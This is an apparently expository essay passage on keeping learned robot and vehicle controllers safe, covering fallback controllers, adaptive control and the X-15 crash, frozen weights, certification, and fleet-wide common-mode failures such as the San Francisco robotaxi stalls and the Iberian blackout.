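Runtime assurance replaces the human fallback with a second controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. The learned policy normally controls the plant, while a monitor checks how close the plant is to a boundary. If the plant reaches the boundary, the simple controller takes over and brings it back. The boundary has to lie inside the region from which the simple controller can recover, because a state can be harmless in itself even when the controller can no longer prevent later harm.

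On the scooter, where full power is a command of 1 or −1, the limit for recovery is a tilt of 10 degrees. At worst, a learned policy applies full power in the wrong direction, which changes a tilt of x degrees to 1.1x + 1 in one step. A tilt of 8 degrees becomes 9.8, which is still recoverable. If the simple controller takes over at every tilt of 8 degrees or more, the scooter stays up whatever the learned policy does.

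The proof does not depend on the policy's weights or training data, so it applies even to a policy that has never encountered the current conditions or one that outputs random commands. It still relies on assumptions about the rest of the scooter.

The tilt sensor must be accurate for this check to work. If it reads 4 degrees too low, it shows 7 degrees at a true tilt of 11, so the learned policy keeps running on a scooter that can no longer be kept upright. Accurate readings are harder to ensure in a car, because the distance to the vehicle ahead may come from the same cameras that glare has blinded. An independent sensor such as radar would make the check much more useful.

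The fallback controller also has to take over fast enough. If it takes over one step late, the policy can give two bad commands in a row, and the tilt can grow from 8 degrees to 9.8 and then 11.8. To allow for this delay, the boundary would have to move in to about 6.5 degrees.

The simple controller has to work on the plant in its current condition. If a flat battery halves the motor's effect, the limit falls to 5 degrees, and a takeover at 8 degrees comes too late. Engineers can allow for this by lowering the boundary, but to cover both a healthy motor that pushes the wrong way and a weak one that has to correct the result, they would have to lower it to about 3.6 degrees. The simple controller would then take over far more often, including on many bumps the learned policy could have handled.

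The filter that corrected insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients is a related design, but it relied on a learned forecast.

### Where the machine can go

A fallback also needs a safe state that the simple controller can reach. A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stop, but a humanoid robot that switches off its motors falls over.

A car is one of the easier cases because it can stop within seconds, but where it stops matters. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports that a Model 3 was stationary on a freeway in Mesa with its driver assistance engaged before a fatal collision from behind. A very similar death occurred in Florida a few weeks earlier. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, adds that Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so it is unclear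 whether a fallback, a false alarm or something else stopped the cars. In both cases, a stationary car in a live lane was itself the hazard. Stopping on the hard shoulder is safer, but it takes longer and requires the car to steer and see. When a whole fleet stops at once, its requests for help can also overwhelm the remote staff.

An aeroplane can't stop in the air because it needs forward speed to stay up. Its safe state is on a runway, which may be an hour away. A backup controller has to fly for that hour and then land, possibly with the same iced-up sensors or damaged wing that made the learned policy fail. It will be simpler than the learned policy only if it can give up some goals, such as reaching the original destination or saving fuel.

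Switching off the controller does not make a reactor safer if its reaction gives off heat. Suppose the reactor that produces 1,000 kilowatts at its working temperature, and 30 more for each extra degree, holds 10 tonnes of liquid that takes 20,000 kilojoules to warm by one degree. If a fallback shuts everything down, including the cooling pumps, the liquid is 19 degrees hotter after five minutes, 49 after ten and 95 after fifteen. Real reactions often speed up more steeply with temperature than this, but they also use up their ingredients, which slows them.

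Closing the feed valve stops new material from coming in, but what is already in the vessel keeps reacting. The safe state is a cold reactor, and reaching it requires emergency cooling, a chemical that stops the reaction, or a tank to drain the contents into. Engineers have to build this equipment in advance, maintain it, and size it for a late alarm. After ten minutes without cooling, this reactor gives off about 2,460 kilowatts, so cooling equipment designed for 1,500 kilowatts could no longer bring the temperature down.

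## Whether a controller that adapts in operation would be safer

The simple controller that takes over the scooter at a tilt of 8 degrees is designed for a healthy motor, so it acts too late if a flat battery has halved the motor's effect. Letting a controller adapt while it runs is appealing because it could detect the weaker motor and take over sooner.

Adaptation could keep the scooter upright when its motor is too strong. At b = 2.5, the fixed rule u = −0.9x multiplies the tilt by −1.15 at each step, and the scooter falls. A controller that stores its last command can calculate b from the result. Suppose the tilt is 1 degree, the controller commands −0.9, and the tilt becomes −1.15 degrees. Without a command the tilt would have been 1.1 degrees, so the command changed it by −2.25 degrees, and b must be 2.25/0.9 = 2.5. The controller then commands −0.9/2.5 = −0.36 times the tilt, and each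 step cuts the tilt to a fifth, as the designer intended.

A network with fixed weights could hold the estimate of b in its memory, while an adaptive controller would overwrite the constant 0.9, and both could issue the same commands. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* that where the information is stored still matters, because it determines how long the information lasts and what a reset does. Clearing the memory restores the original controller, but changed weights remain until someone reloads the old ones.

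A policy that looks only at the current state can't adapt to changed conditions. Han and Feng (2026) prove in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that some of its errors are unavoidable. Suppose a car can be in the same state on a dry road and on ice, but needs different braking on each, and the wrong choice adds at least δ to its loss. If the policy picks the dry-road braking with probability p, its expected loss is at least (1 − p)δ on the dry road and pδ on ice. These two bounds add up to δ, so the expected loss on at least one of the roads is δ/2 or more, however much data the policy trained on. A policy with memory can avoid this loss if it can tell from the last few seconds which road it is on.

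### The same faults with and without adaptation

Zhang and colleagues compared these designs on the same simulated arm and policy under seven hidden physical changes, including weaker commands, a payload and weak joints. The table shows success rates in per cent for the frozen policy alone and with one added memory, for three of the six methods that update weights during operation, and for their own method, RoboAda.

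| Design | Hidden changes | Healthy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 33.0 | 95.0 |
| Added memory with fixed weights | 44.8 | 90.0 |
| Weight updates (GrBAL) | 52.3 | 81.3 |
| Weight updates (ALRA) | 46.8 | 95.0 |
| Weight updates (TTT layer) | 30.2 | 47.5 |
| RoboAda | 69.6 | 95.0 |

Most of the adaptive methods helped when something had changed, but several made performance worse when nothing had. GrBAL was the best of the updating methods on a changed robot, where it gained 19.3 points over the frozen policy. On a healthy robot it lost 13.7 points, turning about one success in seven into a failure. It therefore does better overall than the frozen policy only if more than about 42 per cent of robots have changes like these.

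RoboAda avoids most of this harm by keeping "nothing has changed" as one of its hypotheses. It also considers whether the robot scales or offsets every command, and whether the response depends on the robot's state, as when a load is added at the grasp. Hypotheses that better predict the robot's next movements get more weight. Suppose the policy plans a movement of 2 centimetres, and the hypothesis that the robot moves half as far as commanded has a weight of 0.8, while the hypothesis that it is unchanged has a weight of 0.2. The command x that minimises 0.8(0.5x − 2)² + 0.2(x − 2)² is 3 centimetres, which is between the 4 centimetres that would be right for the half-strength robot and the 2 that would be right for the unchanged one.

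The compromise matters most when the disturbance is random and there is nothing to learn. Under such noise, the frozen policy succeeded in 58.9 per cent of attempts and the version with weighted hypotheses in 62.8 per cent. Replacing the weighted hypotheses with a single fitted model of the robot cut success to 50.9 per cent for a simple model and 31.2 per cent for a flexible one, because the models fitted the noise and passed it on to the commands. Zhang and colleagues re-implemented the competing methods, so the ranking may favour RoboAda, but any adaptive design has to address the harm that adaptation can do to a healthy robot.

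### Fixed weights that learn from recent motion

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) is the standard example of a walking controller that adapts through memory. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained it in simulation and ran it on a 12-kilogram four-legged robot.

Training has two stages. In the first, the simulator supplies 17 values describing the robot and its surroundings, such as friction, payload and motor strength. A network compresses these values into eight numbers, and the policy learns to walk with the eight numbers as an extra input. In the second stage, another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of movements and commands. This works because the same command moves a leg differently on oil than on concrete. The 17 values aren't available on the real robot, so the policy uses the module's estimate instead. The module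 updates this estimate ten times a second, while the policy issues 100 commands a second.

Kumar and colleagues collected the module's training data while the robot was acting on the module's own imperfect estimates. As in DAgger, the reason was that recordings of smooth walking contain no stumbles.

In simulation, RMA succeeded in 73.5 per cent of episodes, and in 52.1 per cent with the module off. A policy trained on the same variety of conditions without estimating them succeeded in 62.4 per cent, and one that received the true values in 76.2 per cent. The real robot, running RMA with plastic over its feet, crossed an oily sheet in 90 per cent of runs. In one run that Kumar and colleagues analysed, the estimate shifted when the feet began to slip and stayed shifted after the robot regained its regular gait.

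So a policy can learn while its weights are frozen. This one detected that the floor was slippery and changed its gait.

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one network on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels, and let it keep its memory when it tried again after a fall. In simulation, on ten robot models not used in training, it covered on average 96 per cent of the distance to a goal without practice and 98 per cent after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot covered 99 per cent.

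Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a real four-legged robot while it was walking. The robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs within two to three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before large thigh swings began to move it along. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell at first and walked stably on the third attempt. These are demonstrations, so they don't show how often such recoveries fail.

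A controller that learns in operation can fail before it has adapted. A small robot can fall twice on the way to a good gait, but a car that skids on an icy bend may crash before it can try again. The controller may also forget what it learned. Liu and colleagues give an example of a network that can use at most about 18 seconds of experience, so a robot that stood still for longer might have to learn again that its knee is locked.

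Similar designs now exist for lifting and handling. *SplitAdapter* (2026) freezes a humanoid's lifting policy and adds modules that estimate the mass of the box. In *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026), a real robot arm with a hidden 200-gram weight on its hand had to place one cube beside another. In the recorded runs, the weight lowered the carried cube from an average height of 19.4 centimetres to 17.0, so it struck the target. A system that tested the arm's response before each attempt raised the average back to 19.0. Success rose from 4 in 10 attempts to 8 in 10, although chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six.

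### The adaptation rule has a training distribution too

RMA's module learned to interpret movements under particular conditions, such as payloads of 0 to 6 kilograms and motors at 90 to 110 per cent of their normal strength. Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover the situations the robot will encounter. Their simulated tests went only slightly beyond the training range, to payloads of 7 kilograms and motors at 122 per cent of normal strength.

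Adaptive controllers can sometimes handle conditions outside their training range. The real robot often carried 12 kilograms, its own weight, and LocoFormer controlled three-legged robots, which were not in its training. But the module always outputs eight numbers, even for a fault that none of the 17 values describes. If a joint sensor started to read backwards, the module would still represent the resulting movements as some mixture of friction, load and motor strength, and the policy would respond to that mixture.

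The period before the estimate settles is also risky. Han and Feng's policy therefore starts cautiously, evaluating each action by its worst likely costs, and becomes less cautious as evidence about the surroundings builds up. In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 10, this kept the average cost in unfamiliar environments at 8.9, compared with 35.9 for a policy trained by ordinary domain randomisation. Without the cautious start, the cost exceeded the limit until the policy had enough experience. Caution reduced the reward from 83 to 50. The safety proof assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the training environments, and Han and Feng leave sudden changes, such as a dry road turning icy, to future work.

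### Adaptive control and the X-15

Engineers built autopilots that changed their settings in flight long before they used neural networks for flight control. Hovakimyan, a specialist in adaptive control, recounts in lecture slides that the autopilots of the early 1950s had to work over such a wide range of altitudes and speeds that no single fixed setting was good enough. Engineers could either prepare a table of settings for different conditions, which is called gain scheduling, or let the controller adjust itself.

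An adaptive controller runs two loops. The inner loop is ordinary feedback from measurement to command. The outer loop compares the machine's behaviour with the designer's target or a prediction, and changes the inner loop's settings to reduce the difference. The scooter that estimated b = 2.5 from one bad step was adapting in this way.

Adaptive control can work on real aircraft. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a test in which engineers used the flaps to make a small aircraft less stable in roll. With the adaptive autopilot, the aircraft rolled from side to side a few times, then flew as expected, while a human pilot found the same aircraft difficult to fly. *Experimental Flight Testing of a Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2022) reports that adding an adaptive layer to a small aircraft's fixed autopilot improved its performance.

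The best-known failure is the crash of an X-15, an American rocket plane, on 15 November 1967. Its adaptive system, built by Honeywell, kept raising its gain, the strength of its response, until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly, and then lowered it. This gave a strong response in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect. The gain has to come down in dense air because the surfaces have much more effect there, which is like raising b on the scooter.

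NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the accident to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment that spread to the plane's guidance and control, so the adaptive system did not start the trouble. Orr, Statler and Barshi reconstructed the flight and found that failures of power, flight control and instruments strongly affected the pilot's decisions. They also fault the design of the displays and controls. The plane went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. As it fell into thicker air, the adaptive system made it pitch up and down, and the growing motion broke it apart, according to The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017). The pilot, Michael Adams, died.

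The usual explanation is that the gain stayed too high for the dense air because the control surfaces were already moving as fast as their motors allowed, which prevented the system from detecting the oscillation that should have made it lower the gain. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reproduced the circumstances with a detailed simulation of the aircraft and the original controller, and proposed an adaptive design with a proof of stability.

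Despite the X-15 accident, NASA has since adopted an adaptive control system for its Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues had reviewed the accident for NASA to reduce the risk to new vehicles.

### Gains that never stop growing

By the early 1980s, several adaptive algorithms had proofs of stability, but the proofs assumed that the controller's model had the same form as the plant. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these algorithms could fail when the plant had an extra fast response that the model left out. Most real machines have such a response. A command that oscillated at the wrong frequency, or a small persistent disturbance, could then drive the controller's gains up until the loop became unstable.

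In the scooter example, a little sensor noise is enough to make an adaptive controller unstable. Suppose the command is −kx, and the controller raises k by 0.01 times the square of each tilt reading, since a remaining tilt suggests that the response is too weak. With a perfect sensor, the tilt dies away and k stops rising. But if the readings carry random noise of about 0.3 degrees, their square averages at least 0.09, so k grows by an average of at least 0.0009 a step even when the scooter is upright. With the motor working normally (b = 1), the scooter becomes unstable when k passes 2.1. Starting from 0.9, k reaches that point within about 1,300 steps, or a little over two minutes.

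Later designs restrict the outer loop. They may stop updating when the error is no larger than the noise, pull the gains gently back towards their starting values, or keep them within fixed limits. If the scooter's k can't exceed 1.5, noise can't push the multiplier below −0.4, which is stable. But the limit also restricts what the controller can adapt to. If the motor's effect fell to 0.05, keeping the scooter up would require k above 2.

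The outer loop must also account for the motors' limits. A motor at full power doesn't respond to a larger command, so an update rule that ignores this may raise the gain further, as if it were too low. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) reports simulations of an unstable hypersonic vehicle in which an adaptive controller performed acceptably only if its update rule accounted for these limits. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, combine a prepared table of settings with an adaptive part, and prove that the aircraft's motion stays bounded if the pilot's commands change slowly enough. These proofs answer much of Rohrs and colleagues' criticism, but each depends on conditions that someone must check on the actual machine.

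### Two designs from 2026

In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) let a neural policy change its weights after every step without a teacher. They train several networks on the same task, but hide a different random part of the sensor readings from each one. If a sensor fails, the system still has some networks that never depended on it. The system combines the networks' proposed commands, giving more influence to the more confident networks, and trains every network towards the combined command.

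Suppose a network with good inputs proposes a command of 0.5 with a variance of 0.01, and a second network with a faulty sensor proposes −0.3 with a variance of 0.09. The second network gets a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, so the combined command is 0.42, and training moves the second network's output towards it. If the variances were swapped, the combined command would be −0.22 and training would make the first network worse. The method therefore depends on networks producing higher variances when their inputs are wrong.

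In simulation, a constant error in one joint reading left a four-legged robot unable to move. With learning switched on, the ensembles in which each network received only some of the sensor readings recovered to nearly their original performance over 100 episodes, but an ensemble in which every network received all the readings did not recover. After a sensor failed completely, recovery was only partial. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested several failures at once, or a real robot, which might not survive the early episodes.

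The hybrid by Saxena and colleagues restricts adaptation much more. Once the frozen policy has brought the gripper to a block, the adaptive controller wobbles each command slightly and measures the block's distance from its goal. On average, the wobbles move the block closer to its goal. Each command is a cosine times a fixed amplitude, so even a wrong measurement cannot make a command exceed that amplitude.

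Saxena and colleagues prove that the block gets close to its goal within a time of at most

- distance ÷ (adaptive speed − friction effect − goal speed)

With a distance of 0.4 metres, an adaptive speed of 0.5 metres a second, a friction effect of 0.2 and a goal moving at 0.1 metres a second, the limit is 2 seconds. The guarantee no longer holds if the friction effect exceeds 0.4. The proof also requires the wobble to be fast enough.

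The frozen policy had trained with a friction coefficient of 1.0. On a simulated table with patches where the coefficient was 0.8, 1.2 or 1.5, it lost contact with the block in the roughest area. The adaptive controller pushed the block off the table when used alone, but the two delivered it when used together. The published results are example paths without success rates, and the system can't yet hand control back to the frozen policy if the gripper loses the block.

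### Hand-written rules outside their range

A controller that does no learning can still fail outside the conditions it was designed for. The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. According to the official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, its navigation units reused software from Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 4 gained horizontal speed too slowly to reach that limit, but Ariane 5 exceeded it, and the active unit shut down. The backup unit had already failed in the same way. The main computer then interpreted an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

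On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at each activation, and it activated again after the pilots had countered it. The plane crashed, killing 189 people. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

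MCAS also followed its rule in circumstances its designers had not adequately provided for. Learning in operation would probably not have helped in either case. A learning controller on Ariane 5 would have received the same error message in place of flight data, and one on the 737 MAX could not have detected from a single sensor that the reading was wrong. Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and can't command more stabilizer movement than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

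### The case for freezing

Investigators reproduced flight 501's failure by feeding its trajectory to the same software on the ground, which was possible because the controller was fixed. To reproduce a learning controller's failure, investigators need the exact weights it had at that moment, which may differ from those in every other machine.

Freezing the weights also lets testers combine results from many runs. About 3,000 test runs without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs under the test conditions. If the weights change after each run, each run tests a slightly different policy. Memory weakens this advantage, because a policy like RMA can respond differently to the same state depending on what happened in the previous half-second. Even if each of its 50 stored steps recorded only whether a foot had slipped, there would be about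 10¹⁵ possible histories, although a tester can reset the memory and replay any one of them.

Freezing a controller's weights also prevents further training from erasing what it has learned. A car that kept training through a long, dry summer might lose its ability to drive on ice, because the recent data would include no icy roads.

False data, from a fault or an attacker, are a related danger. Suppose the scooter's sensor shows only 40 per cent of the true tilt for a minute. The frozen policy's multiplier becomes 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.74, so the scooter stays up, and the multiplier returns to 0.2 when the sensor recovers. The adaptive controller reacts as if the motor had weakened and raises its response from 0.9 to 2.25. This works well until the sensor recovers, when the multiplier becomes 1.1 − 2.25 = −1.15 and the tilt grows until the controller has relearned. An attacker who altered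 the weights of a controller that learns more slowly could cause harm long after the attack ended. Freezing the weights prevents this during operation, but false data can still get into the logs that a developer uses to train the next release.

### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation regulators have started with frozen models. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish training before approval and stay fixed afterwards. The FAA is similarly cautious about systems that keep learning.

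The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have drafted a joint process (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning. It too deals with models trained before they enter service.

The developer of a frozen model still needs to show that it is safe. In its paper, EASA asks the developer to define the conditions in which the model will operate and to show that the training data represent them. A policy with memory seems to fit this approach because its weights are frozen, but the evidence would have to cover sequences of events as well as single situations.

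### What freezing does to each failure route

The table compares a policy whose weights stay fixed during operation with one whose weights keep changing. A policy that adapts only through memory counts as frozen.

| Failure route | Effect of freezing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights drift, or the policy loses a skill it hasn't used lately | Removes it | Nothing changes the weights in service |
| False operating data corrupt the weights | Removes it between releases | The data can still enter the next round of training |
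| Adaptive gains grow until the loop is unstable | Removes it from the policy | An adaptive part added around the policy can still do this |
| The machine enters an unfamiliar state | Leaves it | The policy must act before any learning could help |
| A load or fault suddenly changes the machine | Leaves it | Feedback or memory may cope, and weight updates may come too late |
| Wear slowly changes the machine | Makes it worse | The mismatch can grow until the next release, whereas a sound adaptive controller would follow it |
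| A sensor gives wrong readings | Leaves it | Learning might repair the response or adapt to the false reading |
| A new operating regime calls for a different action | Leaves it | Experience corrects the policy only if something marks the old action as wrong |
| An imitator's small errors compound | Leaves it | The policy still lacks examples of recovery |
| Training produced the wrong aim | Leaves it | The aim can't drift, but experience can't correct it either |
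| A software release brings a fault, as with Waymo's school buses | Leaves it | The fault stays until the next release, though one correction then fits every car |
| Every copy has the same weakness | Makes it worse | Copies that learned separately might come to differ |

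## When many copies fail together, and whether the harm could be catastrophic

Copying a frozen network also copies its weaknesses. If a company runs the same weights in 3,000 cars, the tyres, motors and cameras wear out at different times, but every car uses the same function to turn camera images into commands. If that function steers badly in some unusual light, it can do so in every car that meets that light. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several units fail together for one shared reason. Such failures do the most damage in systems that rely on the extra units as backups.

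### Three channels with one weakness

Suppose a reactor has three shutdown channels, any one of which can shut it down, and each has a 0.001 probability of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.001³, or one in a billion.

The usual correction for shared causes is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures strike every channel at once, as Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain. The probability that all three fail is then about

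- β × 0.001 + ((1 − β) × 0.001)³

If 5 per cent of failures share a cause, the chance that all three channels fail together is about 5 in 100,000, or 50,000 times what it would be if they failed independently. If 99 per cent do, the chance is nearly 1 in 1,000, and the second and third channels add almost no protection. A fourth channel wouldn't help in either case, because the shared-cause term doesn't depend on the number of channels.

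The international safety standard IEC 61508 estimates β with a checklist of 37 questions on matters such as how well the channels are separated. Rausand and Lundteigen give its range as 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and the devices that act on the plant. For copies of one network, β could be far higher. Suppose each channel has a failure probability of 0.001, of which 0.0001 comes from random chip failures and 0.0009 from conditions that the weights handle badly. If all three copies read the same sensors, they make the same mistakes in those conditions, and β is 90 per cent. Giving each copy its own camera would lower β only a little, because conditions such as fog affect all three cameras.

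In that example, fog is the root cause, and the shared weights are what engineers call the coupling factor, the property that makes several units vulnerable to the same cause. Nobody can remove the fog, so the designer has to weaken the coupling, for example by adding radar or a second controller of a different design. Retraining the same network from different random starting weights may not be enough, since the five policies that Ahmed and Begum trained separately tended to choose the same wrong action.

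Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem in ordinary software for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) states that identical copies of software can make redundant systems vulnerable, because an unexpected plant condition may trigger the same hidden defect in all of them. NRC staff think traditional design analysis can't predict how likely this is, and instead review what the plant would do if it happened. That seems a sensible approach to learned policies too, since their behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is at least as hard to predict.

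A shared weakness can make a fleet's failures happen together without raising their average number. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls a day, and more than ten stall on the same day only about once in 100 million days. If the stalls all have the same cause, no cars stall on most days, but the whole fleet stalls about once in 1,000 days. The average is one stall a day in both cases. A city with ten tow trucks could handle the independent stalls almost indefinitely, but it couldn't handle the whole fleet stalling at once.

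### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

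But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars stood in the road waiting for a reply.

A surge in requests for help can stop most of such a fleet. Suppose each of 1,000 cars requests help once every 100 minutes of driving, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. The fleet sends about 10 requests a minute, so hardly any cars wait. Then a power cut makes each car request help every 20 minutes of driving. The queue grows until only 400 cars are still driving, because 400 cars send 20 requests a minute, which the staff can keep up with. The other 600 are stopped, each waiting about half an hour. Doubling the staff would reduce this to 200 cars waiting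 five minutes each.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a later hearing by the city agency SFCTA. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff were once on hold for 53 minutes.

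Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That fits Waymo's account. Each request was reasonable by itself, and the policy mostly crossed the junctions correctly. But the cars shared a cautious rule and a limited number of people to answer their requests. The event is therefore good evidence that a change in conditions can overwhelm a whole fleet's fallback, but weak evidence that identical weights produce identical bad commands.

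Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting confirmation. This removes much of the queue of requests, but a mistaken alert could also reach every car.

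### Wuhan's stopped cars

At least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) adds that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours and some didn't dare get out into heavy traffic. There were minor collisions but no reported injuries, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

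The Wuhan outage looks much like what happened in San Francisco, but the likely cause is different. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. He also said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) left open whether the communications or the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop". Four weeks later, Baidu had not commented on the cause, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

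If Zhu is right, the frozen weights had little to do with the cars stopping. The same cars with 100 different driving networks would also have stopped if they all relied on one connection. So a maker who wants to prevent fleet-wide failures has to look for everything the cars share, including the network connection, the maps and the help desk.

### Solar inverters that misread the grid

Power grids provide a longer record of what happens when thousands of machines follow the same fixed rule. An inverter turns a solar plant's direct current into alternating current for the grid. It also measures the grid's frequency, which should be 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America, and disconnects if the frequency moves too far from that value.

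On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a high-voltage line. Protective equipment cleared the short circuit in about 42 milliseconds. The short circuit did not directly disconnect any solar plant from the grid, but the grid still lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar generation.

The investigation, NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), found that about 700 megawatts of this came from inverters that had miscalculated the frequency. The fault had suddenly shifted the timing of the voltage wave. At 60 hertz, a cycle takes 16.7 milliseconds. If a fault delays the wave by 1 millisecond, one cycle seems to take 17.7 milliseconds, and a simple calculation gives 56.6 hertz. The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or below. The grid's true frequency never fell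 below 59.867 hertz.

The shared cause went back to a table in NERC's reliability standard. The table listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 hertz, and many manufacturers took this to mean that their inverters had to disconnect at that frequency. NERC's investigators recommended clarifying that an inverter may disconnect there to protect itself, but doesn't have to. The remedy for the affected inverters was to wait five seconds before acting on a low frequency, which is much longer than a 42-millisecond disturbance lasts.

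Most of the remaining lost generation, about 450 megawatts, came from inverters that paused because the voltage was low. They measured the voltage correctly, but pausing all at once was bad for the grid. In simulations of a larger disturbance, a single fault exposed about 7,200 megawatts of inverters to a voltage low enough to make them pause.

The inverters had no learned policy, but they failed much as identical frozen networks might. A brief change outside the expected conditions gave many sensors a false reading, and the same rule turned those readings into the same wrong command. The grid's frequency recovered in about seven minutes, but similar disconnections continued. The investigators counted eleven between August 2016 and May 2017, and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more widespread losses of solar, wind or battery output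 between March and June 2024. These events may not all have had the same cause as the first.

### What the Iberian blackout adds

On 28 April 2025, a blackout in Spain and Portugal cut power to more than 50 million people. The final report on the blackout supports only part of the comparison with identical controllers failing together.

Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, with no feedback from the voltage, which was the quantity that needed controlling. With a ratio of 0.2, for example, a plant that cuts its output from 500 to 300 megawatts also cuts its absorption from 100 to 60 units, which raises the voltage further even if it is already too high.

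Just after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage rose. Some generators disconnected to protect themselves, which further reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage again. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds.

This was mainly a cascade, in which each failure helps to cause the next. Rausand and Lundteigen list cascades separately from common-cause failures. The generators' protection settings also differed. Some plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to tolerate, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Agora Energiewende, a think tank, concludes that "the problem was inconsistency". It would have been safer for every plant to share the same correct settings, so making controllers different doesn't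 protect a system if many of them are wrong.

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, identifies no single root cause. Conventional power stations, as well as renewable plants, gave too little voltage support. Operators had to manually switch on other equipment that absorbs reactive power. About 58 per cent of that equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators couldn't connect the rest in time.

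The emergency plans are a closer parallel to a frozen policy outside its training conditions. They worked as designed, disconnecting customers to balance a shortage of generation. But engineers had designed them mainly for falling frequency, and disconnecting customers does not lower a voltage that is too high. The investigators' recommendations include more automatic control. They want the plans to cover fast changes in voltage as well, generators to respond to the voltage, and the absorbing equipment to switch on automatically.

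### Five conditions for a catastrophe

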